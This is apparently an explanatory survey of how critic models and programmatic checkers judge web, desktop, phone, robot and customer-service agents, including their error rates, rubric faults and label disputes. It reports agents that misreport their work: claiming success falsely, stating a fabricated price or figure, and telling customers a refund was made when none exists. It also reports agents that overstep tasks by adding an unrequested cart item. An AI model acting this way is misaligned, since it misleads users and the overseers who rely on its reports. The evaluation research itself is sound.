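The system then rates each screenshot's relevance to each requirement from 0 to 10. In this run, screenshot 9 scored 10 for identifying the face wash and 0 for the other two requirements, while the last screenshot scored 10 for the purchase. For each requirement, the system keeps the few highest-scoring screenshots and breaks ties in favor of later ones, because they show the more recent state.

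Further calls examine the chosen screenshots and rescore the requirements. In one case, the recommended brand was Cardon, but the agent had written "Caron" in its notes. The critic couldn't have found the mistake from the written record alone, and it deducted a point after comparing the record with the screenshot.

The designers score each run twice because a model that has the screenshots from the start may use them to fill in claims the agent made without any basis. A difference between the two scores marks a claim for closer inspection. In another run, this kind of comparison showed that an agent had reported a model's improvement on an image-captioning measure as 6.2%, when the research abstract on its screen gave 2.8%.

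The next call checks for side effects, meaning lasting changes that the user didn't request. The face wash task is expected to leave an item in the cart, but in another task the user only wanted to compare two shops' shipping options for a coolant sensor, and the agent added the sensor to the cart. This check is a separate step because a rubric written from the task alone probably wouldn't include "leave the cart empty".

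The verifier ends with two verdicts. The process score is the share of available points the agent earned, and 80% or more counts as success. The outcome verdict is a separate yes or no on whether the user got what they asked for. If the face wash was out of stock and the agent clearly reported this, the process would count as a success and the outcome as a failure. The agent loses a point for the misspelled brand, but this shouldn't change the outcome if the right product is in the cart, because the designers instruct the critic to distinguish minor faults from critical ones.

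This process takes many more calls than a single-prompt critic. A run with 47 screenshots and three requirements needed 65 calls, although most of them can run in parallel.

### Faults in the rubric

A bad rubric can produce a wrong verdict even if the critic scores every item correctly. The designers found several faults in their early rubrics.

The most damaging rubric flaw was including requirements that the user never stated. One task was to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and then find songs by its performers on Spotify. The early rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs, so the agent earned 5 of 9 points and failed. Without the invented requirements, it earned 5 of 6 for the same work and passed.

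Another fault was counting one mistake several times. In one task, an agent had to identify which member of either of two boy bands had the longest last name, then find his net worth. It chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is one letter longer, and correctly looked up Timberlake's net worth. The verifier now deducts points for the wrong choice but not for the lookup. The outcome is still a failure because the user gets the wrong answer.

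In early versions, a single call wrote the rubric and scored the run. Because the model had seen the run, it tended to write requirements that the agent had already met, so the rubric now comes first. But a rubric written without seeing the website may rest on false assumptions. For example, a user might ask for the price of a window seat on a direct flight when no direct flight exists. The designers handle this with conditional requirements, which count only if their condition holds, and with a later call that checks the rubric's assumptions. In *VeriCUA*, Sun and colleagues instead let their critic inspect the app or recording before it writes the rubric. That avoids false assumptions but brings back some risk that the requirements will be fitted to what the agent did.

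The Universal Verifier's rules for evidence also reverse the instruction in WebVoyager's evaluator. If an agent states a price that appears in no screenshot, the Universal Verifier treats the price as fabricated and fails the run. It also fails an agent that didn't look far enough, such as one that names the best hockey team in a conference after checking only one of its two divisions. But it allows an agent to report that a business has no online booking if none of the pages show any.

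### Results on two sets of runs

The designers tested all three critics on two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent from Microsoft. In-house experts labelled the first set, which has 140 runs on WebTailBench, Microsoft's benchmark of tasks such as shopping and booking travel. The second set has 106 runs on Online-Mind2Web, and at least two outside annotators managed by Browserbase labelled each run. The table compares the critics' verdicts with the human outcome labels.

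| Critic and model | First set: failures accepted | First set: successes rejected | First set: kappa | Second set: failures accepted | Second set: successes rejected | Second set: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's evaluator, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager's evaluator, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 28% | 18% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
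| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 | 26% | 29% | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

The Universal Verifier accepted far fewer failed runs than the original version of either older critic. It still rejected almost a third of the successful runs, so a developer using it to collect training examples would discard many good ones.

The 1% figure is uncertain. The published rates imply that the first set contains only 59 failures, so the verifier accepted less than one of them on average over three runs. A verifier that would wrongly accept 5% of failures in the long run would still have about a one in 20 chance of accepting none of these. The designers also adjusted the verifier's prompts to raise its agreement with this set's labels. According to Microsoft's *Fara-7B*, the project page for the agent, each agent run has only one reviewer, and the released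 set contains 154 runs from a different group of tasks, so the public data may not match the published results exactly.

The second set gives a better idea of how the verifier performs on new tasks. On Browserbase's own 106 runs, the false acceptance rate was 8%, although the company's *building verifiers for computer use agents* gives the rate as "essentially 0%" and states that when the verifier reports a success, the agent really did succeed. Only about 17% of the 106 runs were successes, so precision was a little over 60%, meaning that more than a third of the verifier's approvals were wrong. The original WebVoyager evaluator's precision was much lower, at about 22%.

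All the runs in both sets came from one agent. Li found that the share of failures critics mistake for successes varies widely between agents, so these rates may not hold for a stronger agent.

### A better design or a better model

The comparison with the original versions doesn't separate the effect of the Universal Verifier's more elaborate design from that of its newer model. The designers therefore also ran the older critics on GPT-5.2, without changing their prompts.

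On the first set, the new model lowered the false acceptance rate of WebVoyager's evaluator from 45% to 10% but raised its false rejection rate from 24% to 44%. WebJudge changed in the same way, and its kappa fell. The new model mostly made both evaluators stricter. On the same model, the Universal Verifier made fewer errors of both kinds, which is good evidence that its design helps. On the second set, the Universal Verifier accepted fewer failures than WebVoyager's evaluator on GPT-5.2 (8% compared with 28%) but rejected more successes (31% compared with 18%).

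The designers conclude that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its architecture and not the model. Their tests of it on older models support only part of this. The results below are for the first set, with GPT-4o writing and scoring the rubrics.

| | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, old model (WebVoyager's evaluator, GPT-4o) | 45% | 24% | 0.31 |
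| Old design, new model (WebVoyager's evaluator, GPT-5.2) | 10% | 44% | 0.43 |
| New design, old model (Universal Verifier, GPT-4o) | 36% | 12% | 0.53 |
| New design, new model (Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2) | 1% | 32% | 0.64 |

The new model alone lowered false acceptances, the error the verifier's designers most wanted to reduce, by 35 points, while the new design alone lowered them by 9. The design improved overall agreement more than the model did, and it kept false rejections from rising as much as they did in WebVoyager's evaluator. A developer who ran the same pipeline on a weak model to save money would still accept about a third of the failures.

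GPT-4o was weak mainly at judging. It still accepted 34% of failures when it scored tasks using rubrics written by GPT-5.2. The smaller o4-mini benefited more from GPT-5.2's rubrics, accepting 7% of failures with them compared with 15% with its own.

With the same rubrics, GPT-5.1 had the highest kappa at 0.74, accepting 12% of failures and rejecting 14% of successes. GPT-5.4, the newest model tested, had a kappa of 0.68, accepting 3% of failures and rejecting 26% of successes. A developer can therefore trade one kind of error for the other by changing the scoring model. These tests changed the models but kept the pipeline's steps, so they don't show how much each step contributes.

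### Labels that changed after annotators read the verdict

The outside annotators labelled the second set twice. In the blind stage, they saw the task, the run and the unscored rubric, but not the verifier's conclusions. They then saw its verdict and scores and said whether they agreed.

| Verifier compared with the annotators' labels | Blind stage | After reading the verifier's reasons |
|---|---|---|
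| Kappa | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Failures accepted | 5% | 4% |
| Successes rejected | 62% | 35% |

The kappa of 0.58 in the main results table also comes from the second stage. It is the average over three runs of the verifier, each compared with the labels annotators gave after reading the verifier's reasons. Agreement with the blind labels was clearly lower.

This weakens the designers' claim that the verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with one another. On the blind labels, the only ones the verifier's verdicts couldn't have influenced, its kappa with the annotators was 0.39, while the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.57. The verifier reached the annotators' level of agreement only in the second stage, where its kappa was 0.58 and theirs was 0.53.

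The blind labels may be less accurate, though. The annotators changed about 17% of their outcome judgements, and 31 of the 34 changes were from success to failure. Some of these were plainly corrections. In one run, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the right filters but chose a car when a cheaper one was visible in the results. An annotator had passed the run because the method looked sound. In another run, the agent found a list of neighbourhood maps but never gave it to the user, and the annotator had credited it with finding the maps.

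But the annotators saw only arguments for the verifier's verdict, and a detailed explanation can be persuasive even when it is wrong. A control group shown faulty explanations would have revealed how many labels changed through persuasion alone, but the study didn't include one. Even the blind stage wasn't fully independent, because the annotators used a rubric based on the verifier's interpretation of the task.

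The changed labels also make the older critics look worse, because when an annotator switches a run from success to failure, any critic that accepted it is counted as wrong. This effect is limited, since the second stage had only roughly 13 fewer successes than the first. Even if both older critics had accepted all of those runs, the original WebVoyager evaluator would still have accepted more than half of the failures under the blind labels, and the original WebJudge about 30%. The Universal Verifier accepted 5%, so it has a much lower false acceptance rate whichever labels are right. Its false rejection rate is much less certain and could be anywhere from about 30% to over 60%.

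Two annotators also disagreed about success in the blind stage, before any critic was involved. They gave the same outcome label on 80% of the runs, but agreed on only 73% about whether the agent had worked properly, which is a more subjective question.

### What happens to published scores

The designers used the verifier to rescore runs by Fara-7B and by an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, and compared its scores with those from each benchmark's own critics.

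| Success rate | Benchmark's own critic | Universal Verifier, process | Universal Verifier, outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-5 | 90.6% | 79.4% | 71.0% |
| WebVoyager, Fara-7B | 74.6% | 49.0% | 37.9% |
| Online-Mind2Web, GPT-5 | 62.0% | 64.9% | 48.6% |
| Online-Mind2Web, Fara-7B | 32.2% | 25.8% | 15.8% |

On WebVoyager, the Universal Verifier's outcome verdicts lowered GPT-5's score by about 20 points and halved Fara-7B's, widening the gap between the two agents from 16 points to 33. A lenient evaluator understates such gaps because it counts many of the weaker agent's failures as successes. Microsoft lists Fara-7B's WebVoyager score as 73.5%, which is based on the old evaluator.

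But the new scores are probably too low, because the verifier rejects many successes. The correction formula from the previous section raises Fara-7B's WebVoyager score from 38% to 55% with the first set's error rates (*r* = 32%, *f* = 1%), and to 49% with the second set's. For GPT-5, the first set's rates give an impossible 104%, so the verifier must have rejected a smaller share of GPT-5's successes than of Fara-7B's. GPT-5's true score is probably between 71% and 91%, and these data can't narrow that range.

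WebVoyager scores are high partly because of lenient scoring and partly because many of the tasks are easy. Xue and colleagues wrote an agent that only ran a Google search and opened one of the results, and it solved 51 of 100 sampled tasks.

The designers also disputed some of the human labels in AgentRewardBench. One of their experts reviewed 30 runs that the benchmark's annotators had marked as successful and judged 8 to be failures. In one of the 8, the agent was supposed to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot but opened one with a phone screenshot.

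That mistake seems clear, but the expert applied the Universal Verifier's own guidelines, which may be stricter than the benchmark's. The sample of 30 is small, so the true share of labelled successes that were failures could be anywhere from about 14% to 44%. If it were 27% across the benchmark, and the GPT-4o critic accepted those failures as often as the real successes, its precision there would drop from 70% to about 51%. The dispute therefore gives no reason to think that the earlier test underestimated critics, and it may have overestimated them.

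### Weeks of work, written once

Browserbase tested its agents against a fixed correct path for each task before it used critics. It stopped because websites kept changing and most tasks had many valid solutions. The Universal Verifier needs no code for a new task, but building it took about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts, which one expert refined over 96 experiments and weeks of studying failures. A hand-coded checker for one task would take far less work, so the verifier saves work only if developers use it on many tasks.

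Rubrics also need some upkeep. WebTailBench includes a prewritten rubric for each of its 609 tasks, and Microsoft had to revise them in May 2026 after the dates in many of the tasks had passed.

The designers also tested whether an AI agent could do the expert's job. They gave Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, the general design principles and the pipeline's code with every prompt left blank. The agent wrote new prompts, tested them on the first set of runs, and kept a change only if it raised kappa without raising the false acceptance rate. It reached about 70% of the expert's quality in 5% of the time. It had a head start, though, because the code already contained the sequence of steps the expert had worked out.

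The agent mostly made small adjustments, such as changing a threshold or rewording a rule to fix one failed case. The expert's biggest gains came from more general ideas. After seeing the verifier reject many runs over trivial points, the expert added the rule that separates minor faults from critical ones.

In a second experiment, the agent started from the expert's finished prompts, made 10 attempts to improve them, and kept four. The most useful was a code change that passed the rubric score to the outcome call. If the agent under review had earned at least 95% of the points, the critic now had to name a specific critical problem before it could fail the run.

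Browserbase reports that the research agent outperformed the human expert in this second experiment. The evidence is weak, because kappa varied between 0.64 and 0.71 when the designers reran identical prompts. The agent rejected one set of changes because they lowered kappa, then accepted the same set on its next attempt, after measuring how much kappa varied by chance.

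## Desktop and phone software: critics against checks that read the machine's state

The Universal Verifier works from screenshots because most websites keep their records on servers that outsiders can't inspect. Desktop and phone applications usually keep theirs on the device, in files, databases and settings. A developer who controls the device can write a program to read this state, or let a critic read it.

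Screenshots that all look right can still mislead a critic. In three examples from *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026), an agent types the correct formula into a spreadsheet but closes the window without saving, edits an image but never exports it to the requested file, and adds a browser bookmark that doesn't persist. OSWorld's official checkers mark all three attempts as failures because they check the saved result.

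### Checkers for 33 applications

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents checkers for 33 desktop applications, including browsers, office programs, the music editor MuseScore and the 3D program Blender. The paper calls the checkers hard-coded, but a language model generated them.

For each application, an agent first lists the kinds of state a program could inspect and finds a way to read each one, such as using a browser's debugging interface, querying the application's database, or opening the saved file. It then writes about 18 commands that report this state in a fixed format and tests them against the running software. A later step generates tasks, each with a checklist based on these commands. One Blender task asks for a small hierarchy of objects, and its checks include whether `Torso` is the parent of `Head`. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks with an average of seven checks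 each.

To compare the checkers with a critic, Wei and colleagues sampled 120 tasks and had people judge a finished attempt at each. The checkers and the critic used the same checklists. The critic read the agent's reasoning and actions, chose the steps most likely to contain evidence, and examined the screenshots from those steps. Unlike a one-call judge, it could then request more screenshots.

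| | Agreement with people on whole tasks | Agreement on single requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 113 of 120 (94%) | 97.3% |
| Critic | 95 of 120 (79%) | 92.2% |

The 5-point gap on single requirements grows to 15 points on whole tasks because an attempt passes only if it meets every requirement. If errors were independent, a critic that is right on 92.2% of requirements would judge all seven correctly on 57% of tasks. Actual accuracy on whole tasks is higher because errors cluster in the same tasks, and because one wrong judgement doesn't matter if the attempt also failed another requirement. The lead of 18 tasks is too large to be due to chance.

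### What the critic could not see

In one attempt that Wei and colleagues describe, the agent had to enter "alpha" and "beta" in two adjacent spreadsheet cells but typed both words into one. The screenshot looks nearly the same as it would if the agent had succeeded, especially where the grid lines are thin. A checker that reads the workbook finds both words in one cell and the adjacent cell empty.

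In another attempt, the agent worked in a terminal, where the decisive evidence was an error message and a missing output file. A screenshot captures only the terminal text visible at that moment, so the critic had to guess at the rest. A sharper image might solve the spreadsheet case, but not this one. The critic also had trouble with formatting applied to the wrong selection and with fields inside a partly collapsed panel.

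These examples are all false acceptances, but Wei and colleagues do not report how the critic's 25 errors divide between the two kinds.

A screenshot critic did much better in *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that span several Windows applications. On 100 tasks, its final judgements agreed with two human annotators' with a kappa of 0.83, and most of the errors involved windows that covered or replaced the relevant one. But the annotators also judged from the recorded run, so if an agent forgot to save a file, they and the critic could both miss the error and still agree.

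The annotators in *OpenComputer* also judged completed trajectories. Some of the checkers' seven disagreements with them could therefore be human mistakes.

### Tasks selected because a program can check them

The comparison in *OpenComputer* favours the checkers because Wei and colleagues kept a task only if a program could inspect its result, extending the checkers where necessary. They excluded 17 generated tasks that had a requirement no program could reliably test, such as whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects two particular boxes. Including those 17 alone would hardly change the result, since a sample of 120 tasks would contain about two of them.

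The checklists probably matter more. The system based them on what the checkers can read, and the people and the critic then used the same lists. If a list left out something the user would care about, neither method was marked down for missing it.

Before running the checks, the test software tries to save the agent's work in applications where saving matters, so an agent that forgot to save can still pass. This helps the critic because it removes one kind of failure that screenshots hide.

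A model evaluator also helped make the checkers more accurate. Wei and colleagues had a strong agent attempt 450 simple tasks, then compared the checkers' verdicts with those of a language model that examined the recorded run and the final state. The verdicts differed on 159 tasks. The checker was at fault in 76 of these, and the system fixed 68 of them within three rounds of code changes.

On the 120 attempts that people had judged, the repairs raised the checkers' agreement with those judgments from 85.2% to 94.1%. The critic agreed 79.2% of the time, so before the repairs the checkers led by six points, or about seven attempts, which could be chance. More than half of their final lead came from the repairs, which a language model had prompted.

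One repair involved the photo program darktable. An agent had to import three images, give them all the same tag and rate each one. It did everything correctly, but the checker marked four of the ten requirements as failed because it looked for the tag in the wrong database. The query returned an error, and the checker counted the error as a missing tag. The model evaluator saw the tag on the screen and passed all ten requirements. After the system corrected the query, the checker passed them too.

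This kind of repair starts only when the evaluator and the checker disagree, so a fault in the checker remains if both accept the same unfinished work. A wrong verdict from the evaluator could also lead the system to change a sound checker, though the higher agreement with people suggests that this was uncommon.

### The same model with and without access

*OpenComputer* compares programs that read the machine's state with a model that looks at screenshots, so it can't separate the effect of using a program from the effect of having access to the state. *Interactive Reward Agent* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) kept the model fixed and changed what it could inspect. The comparison used 321 attempts at Linux desktop tasks, with each task's official script as the reference. In one setup, the model saw only the first and last screenshots. In the other, it also listed the conditions for success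 and checked each one by reading files and settings, running commands or operating the interface.

| Critic's model | Accuracy from screenshots | Accuracy with access | Tokens from screenshots | Tokens with access, median (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.5% | 86.9% | 3,050 | 14,900 (59,500) |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.3% | 85.4% | 3,110 | 23,800 (120,000) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 78.8% | 85.0% | 2,980 | 25,900 (139,100) |

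Access added 6 to 9 points for every model, though some of the gain may come from the list of conditions. The typical verdict took five to nine times as many tokens, and a few long investigations pushed the average far higher.

Access to the machine's state also prevents false rejections. In one attempt, the agent had updated a spreadsheet from the command line, but the open window still showed the old values. The screenshot critic rejected the attempt, while the critic with access accepted it after reading the file.

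However, a critic needs to know how to use its access. In a third setup, the critic could operate the interface but had no list of conditions and no direct way to read files. This access helped both GPT models but made Qwen3.6 reject many more successful attempts. Shi, Wu and colleagues suggest that the weaker model took its own failure to find evidence as a sign that the agent had failed.

A critic with access to the machine can also undo the work it is judging as it clicks through an application. The official scripts counted 171 successes among the 321 attempts after the screenshot critics had judged them, but between 152 and 164 after the critics with access had finished. Imperfect replays of the attempts may account for some of the drop.

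This critic worked almost as well as the official scripts for training agents. An agent trained on the critic's verdicts scored 34.0% on OSWorld, compared with 34.9% for one trained on the scripts' verdicts.

In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit across web searches, databases, file systems and office documents. Tools raised GPT-5 mini's F1 score as a critic from 59% to 72% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64% to 77%. These scores are modest, because a critic that accepts everything would get 67% on a set with equal numbers of successes and failures.

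Tools can more than make up for a weaker model. DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools scored higher than the best critic without them, Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 75%. GPT-5 mini with tools scored lower than both. Increasing reasoning effort helped less reliably than adding tools. With tools, GPT-5 mini gained almost four points when its reasoning effort went from low to medium, then lost two at the highest setting.

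### VeriCUA's rules of evidence

In *VeriCUA*, Sun and colleagues give the critic read-only tools for inspecting the machine and let it decide where to look. After the agent stops, the critic explores the device to find the application's folders and the structure of its databases. It then writes a rubric that marks each requirement as essential or optional.

The critic next writes checks for each requirement. A check is a list of reads, such as opening a file, querying a database or taking a screenshot, together with a test of what they return. The test is either a line of code or, where the requirement needs interpretation, a question for another model call. On a live machine, four rules determine what the results can prove:

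- Every finding must cite a read that took place. The software discards any that don't.
- The agent's claim that it has finished can suggest where to look, but it never counts as proof.
- One read of lasting state, such as a saved file, can confirm a requirement. A screenshot can only back up such a read, because what it shows may not last.
- A requirement counts as unmet only if two separate checks contradict it.

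Ordinary software accepts the attempt if the critic has confirmed every essential requirement, rejects it if any is unmet, and otherwise abstains. Under these rules, darktable's failed query alone would not have been enough to fail the attempt.

On phones, the test software also copies the applications' data before the agent starts, so the critic, unlike Voyager's, has a record it can use to tell new files from old ones.

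Sun and colleagues tested the critic on AndroidWorld, OSWorld and ScienceBoard, a benchmark of tasks in scientific software. Gemini 3 Flash served as both the agent and the critic, a form of self-verification. They compared the critic with two other methods that used the same model: a critic that saw only the final screenshot and answered in a single word, and a generated checker, which was a script the model wrote for each task. The script could read the whole device, but the model had to write it without exploring the application, and nobody tested or repaired it.

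### Fewer false acceptances, and many abstentions

| | Failures accepted | Successes accepted | Precision | Attempts decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AndroidWorld** | | | | |
| One-call critic | 15.4% | 69.7% | 79.3% | 100% |
| Generated checker | 16.9% | 84.8% | 77.8% | 100% |
| VeriCUA | 7.7% | 87.9% | 90.6% | 82% |
| **OSWorld** | | | | |
| One-call critic | 27.9% | 75.0% | 68.2% | 100% |
| Generated checker | 25.9% | 78.1% | 70.6% | 100% |
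| VeriCUA | 13.9% | 71.3% | 80.3% | 78% |
| **ScienceBoard** | | | | |
| One-call critic | 24.8% | 60.0% | 42.9% | 100% |
| Generated checker | 21.7% | 72.5% | 50.9% | 100% |
| VeriCUA | 5.4% | 60.0% | 77.4% | 70% |

The 16.9% figure for the generated checker on AndroidWorld is probably too low. The checker's precision and recall imply that it accepted 8 of 41 failures, or about 20%.

On OSWorld, the generated checker could read every file on the machine, yet it accepted almost as many failed attempts as a critic given one screenshot. File access didn't help when the script checked the wrong place, which happened most on ScienceBoard, where the model had weaker knowledge of how the software stores its data. The checkers in *OpenComputer* did far better, but they had been tested and repaired, and their tasks were chosen to suit them.

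VeriCUA accepted fewer successes than the generated checker on both desktop benchmarks, but the table makes it look stricter than it is by counting every abstention as a rejection. On OSWorld it abstained on about 79 of 361 attempts, of which about 42 were successes, judging from the published figures. It explicitly rejected only about four successful attempts. An abstention on OSWorld is therefore a poor guide to whether the agent succeeded, and a developer who counts abstentions as failures misses a quarter of all the successes.

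When VeriCUA gave a verdict on OSWorld, it was right 88.7% of the time. If a person judged the 79 undecided attempts without error, overall accuracy would rise from 79.5% to about 91%. This kind of human review may suit a developer who is checking a benchmark. In training, the developer can discard the undecided attempts, as long as they don't all come from the same kind of task.

Sun and colleagues also looked separately at failed attempts that the agent had reported as complete. VeriCUA rejected about 80% of these. The generated checker rejected very few of them on ScienceBoard, although it accepted only 21.7% of all failed attempts there. In most of the failed attempts on that benchmark, the agent apparently never claimed success, which makes the failure much easier to recognise.

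### Three clips for one video

In one AndroidWorld attempt, the user wanted a single video, but the agent recorded three clips and reported that it had finished. The one-call critic and the generated checker both passed the attempt.

VeriCUA compared the phone's media store, the database that lists its photos and videos, with a copy of the phone's data from before the attempt. It found that the agent had recorded three new clips when the user had asked for one. A final screenshot doesn't show how many clips were recorded, and a script that only tests whether a new video exists would have passed the attempt.

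The critic counted because the prompt for writing rubrics includes a rule that "take one video" means exactly one new video. The rule matches the task so closely that Sun and colleagues probably wrote it with this task or a similar one in mind. As with Voyager's example about raw iron, a person anticipated the difficult case and put the answer in the prompt.

The rule may also be too strict for some users, who might not mind two spare clips. But it is useful to know that the agent left them, and a check that only tests whether a video exists would not detect them.

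Reading the application's records can also identify a success that other methods miss. In another attempt, the agent had to put items into a playback queue in a given order. The other two methods judged the attempt a failure, but VeriCUA found the queue in the player's database, in the right order.

### What access to stored data adds, and what it costs

Sun and colleagues measured the value of these reads by running the critic on 74 AndroidWorld attempts with and without its code tools. Without the tools, it could use only what the interface showed.

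| | Failures accepted | Successes accepted | Attempts decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface only | 3 of 41 | 19 of 33 | 45% | 77.0% |
| Interface and code | 3 of 41 | 29 of 33 | 82% | 90.5% |

The code tools let the critic reach more verdicts, and each additional correct verdict depended on a file or an application's stored data. The tools did not reduce false acceptances. The rules of evidence seem to keep those low with or without the tools, by making the critic abstain when it can't confirm something. If Sun and colleagues had forced the critic to judge every attempt from the interface alone, the missing data would probably have caused more false acceptances and more false rejections.

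Images still help in some cases. On a set of difficult AndroidWorld attempts, combining three passes that relied on code and structured data gave 81% agreement with the official checker. Adding a pass that also examined images raised agreement to 87%.

The critic is less impressive when it has only a recording. On OSReward, it was right on 87.2% of attempts, and a single call to the same model was right on 87.0%. Its lead was larger on the hard subset, at 70.4% against 57.0%, but part of that lead came from the critic being stricter, since most attempts in the subset were failures. This is further evidence that access to the machine matters more than an elaborate procedure.

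Recordings are also more expensive to judge.

| | Tokens per attempt | Time per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Generated checker, live phone | 16,200 | 60 seconds |
| VeriCUA, live phone | 39,200 | 97 seconds |
| VeriCUA, recorded web attempts | 150,000 to 208,000 | not reported |
| VeriCUA, recorded OSReward attempts | 345,000 to 378,000 | not reported |
| Three simpler critics together, recorded OSReward attempts | 33,000 to 35,000 | not reported |

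On a live phone, VeriCUA used about 2.4 times as many tokens as the generated checker. Judging a recording from OSReward took about nine times as many again, probably because the critic had to examine many screenshots when a short database query would have answered the question.

Of the 97 seconds, the model spends about half writing checks and a third evaluating the results. The initial exploration and the device reads together take less than ten seconds. When an agent repeats the same task many times, as in training, the critic can reuse its checks and save much of that work.

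Upgrading the critic that had access to the phone to a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, raised its accuracy on AndroidWorld only slightly, from 90.5% to 91.9%. With the same upgrade, the one-call critic, which had no access to the phone, reached 79.7%, still far below the 90.5% that the weaker model achieved with access.

Checks that read the machine's state need access that is not always available. On AndroidWorld, the test software has administrator rights on a simulated phone and can read everything the official checker reads. But on a customer's phone, the operating system normally prevents one application from reading another's data.

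### When the official checker is wrong

These error rates depend on the benchmarks' own checkers. Sun and colleagues attribute about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false acceptances on OSWorld to mistakes by the official checker, but they do not explain how they identified those cases.

In a separate set of 814 recorded attempts, VeriCUA's verdict contradicted the official label 81 times. A model from a different family judged each of those 81 attempts again without being shown VeriCUA's verdict or the label. Its verdict matched VeriCUA's in 51 cases and the official label in 20, and was inconclusive in the other 10. Of the 57 contradictions on OSWorld, it matched VeriCUA's verdict in 37.

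This support is weaker than it appears, because the second model saw the agent's reasoning, its actions and up to ten screenshots, but none of the files. Evidence of this kind leads critics to pass incomplete work. A person could have settled the question by opening the files.

Other audits make the figure of 18 plausible, though. When Dong and colleagues re-examined 57 attempts that OSWorld had recorded as failures, they found 8 in which the agent had succeeded and 2 in which the task was broken. If the VeriCUA test missed successes at the same rate, about 28 of its 201 recorded failures would be successes.

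OSWorld's tasks and checkers have needed a lot of maintenance. XLANG, the group that makes the benchmark, fixed more than 300 issues in a 2025 update, including some in the checkers. Epoch AI's *OSWorld*, a review of the benchmark, found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. It also found that another 10% rely on live web data, which can change after the check is written.

If all 18 corrections are right, VeriCUA accepted only 10 of 183 real failures (5%), and its precision rises from 80% to 93%. The other two methods would also benefit, but even if they had accepted all 18 of those attempts, they would still have accepted about 21% and 19% of the real failures. The ranking of the three methods is therefore more reliable than their error rates.

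### Robots leave no file to read

No database records whether a robot pushed a peg into a hole, so a critic usually has only the video. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) collected 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources for *FailBench* and tested 13 models as critics. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected. Guessing scores 0.50 on this measure.

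Gemini 3 Flash did best, averaging 0.77. The models did well when they could judge the outcome from which object had moved, but much worse when it depended on contact, such as whether a gripper had closed on an object or a part was fully in place. No model scored above 0.60 on a set of assembly tasks.

Like the critics of desktop agents, the models tended to assume success when the evidence was unclear. In one attempt, three cameras filmed a gripper reaching for grapes. The gripper seemed to hold the grapes from one angle, but the other two views showed them still on the table. Gemma 4, the best open model in the test, received all three views and judged the attempt a success. Longer reasoning did not seem to help, since Gemma 4 wrote more of it for its wrong verdicts than for its right ones.

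Navasardyan and colleagues raised Gemini 3 Flash's score slightly, from 0.773 to 0.797, by having it first mark the part of the picture that would decide the outcome, then judge only that part. The change corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong, and the assembly tasks remained difficult.

Training a model specifically to detect failures did not help either. All five specialised critics scored below the general models they were built from, some slightly and others clearly.

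A newer specialised critic seems at first to contradict this. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained an open model on about 52,600 robot attempts. It reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on 268 held-out attempts from ArmnetBench, a collection of attempts by low-cost robot arms. *FailBench* also includes a sample from ArmnetBench, on which its best model scored 0.78.

Much of that difference comes from newer general models. Chen's starting model scored 88.1% on the same 268 attempts without any robot training, and GPT-6 Astra scored 93.3% from only four video frames. Robot training added 7 points, but the test attempts came from the same physical set-up as some of the training data. On two tasks that Chen left out of training, RoboJev scored 92.5% and its starting model 91.3%, a difference of one attempt in 80.

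RoboJev lost its advantage on 459 attempts from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, scoring 78.2% against 79.4% for its starting model. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 74% and 79%, again from four frames each. More frames might help them, but these newest models did not clearly exceed the level that Navasardyan and colleagues measured. Chen had looked at the test sets during development, so RoboJev's results may be somewhat too high.

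RoboJev takes about 0.26 seconds per verdict and costs about 19 cents in computing per thousand verdicts, not counting video preparation. A developer could use it to sort recordings from a robot it was trained on, after checking a sample by hand.

Unlike VeriCUA, RoboJev cannot abstain, because it returns a probability of success for every video. Chen also gathered 200 videos that robot owners had published online, and one person labelled them. That person could not tell whether the robot had succeeded in 65 of the videos, and Chen left these out of the scores. RoboJev was right on 126 of the other 135.

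## Customer-service agents that report success falsely

The results of a customer-service agent's work are stored in a database, so software can check them exactly if someone has worked out what the database should contain. The customer usually sees only the agent's closing message. If an airline's agent writes that it has refunded $686 but the database contains no refund, the customer has no reason to complain until the money fails to arrive. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this false success and measures how often it happens and whether critics detect it.

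### Comparing the agent's claim with the database

Most of the data come from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer and the agent handles the request. The agent has a written company policy and tools for reading and changing a database. At the end, a program compares the database with the correct final state. Advani collected 9,876 of these conversations from agents built on eight models, and 1,730 of the conversations failed.

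Advani sorted the failures by searching each closing message for phrases used to claim success, such as "successfully", "has been" and "all set", and phrases used to admit failure, such as "I cannot" and "transferring you to a human". A failed conversation counts as a false success if its closing message contains only success phrases, as an honest failure if it contains only failure phrases, and as ambiguous if it contains both or neither. A person who labelled 200 of the failures agreed with this method on 91.5% of them.

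| | Conversations | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
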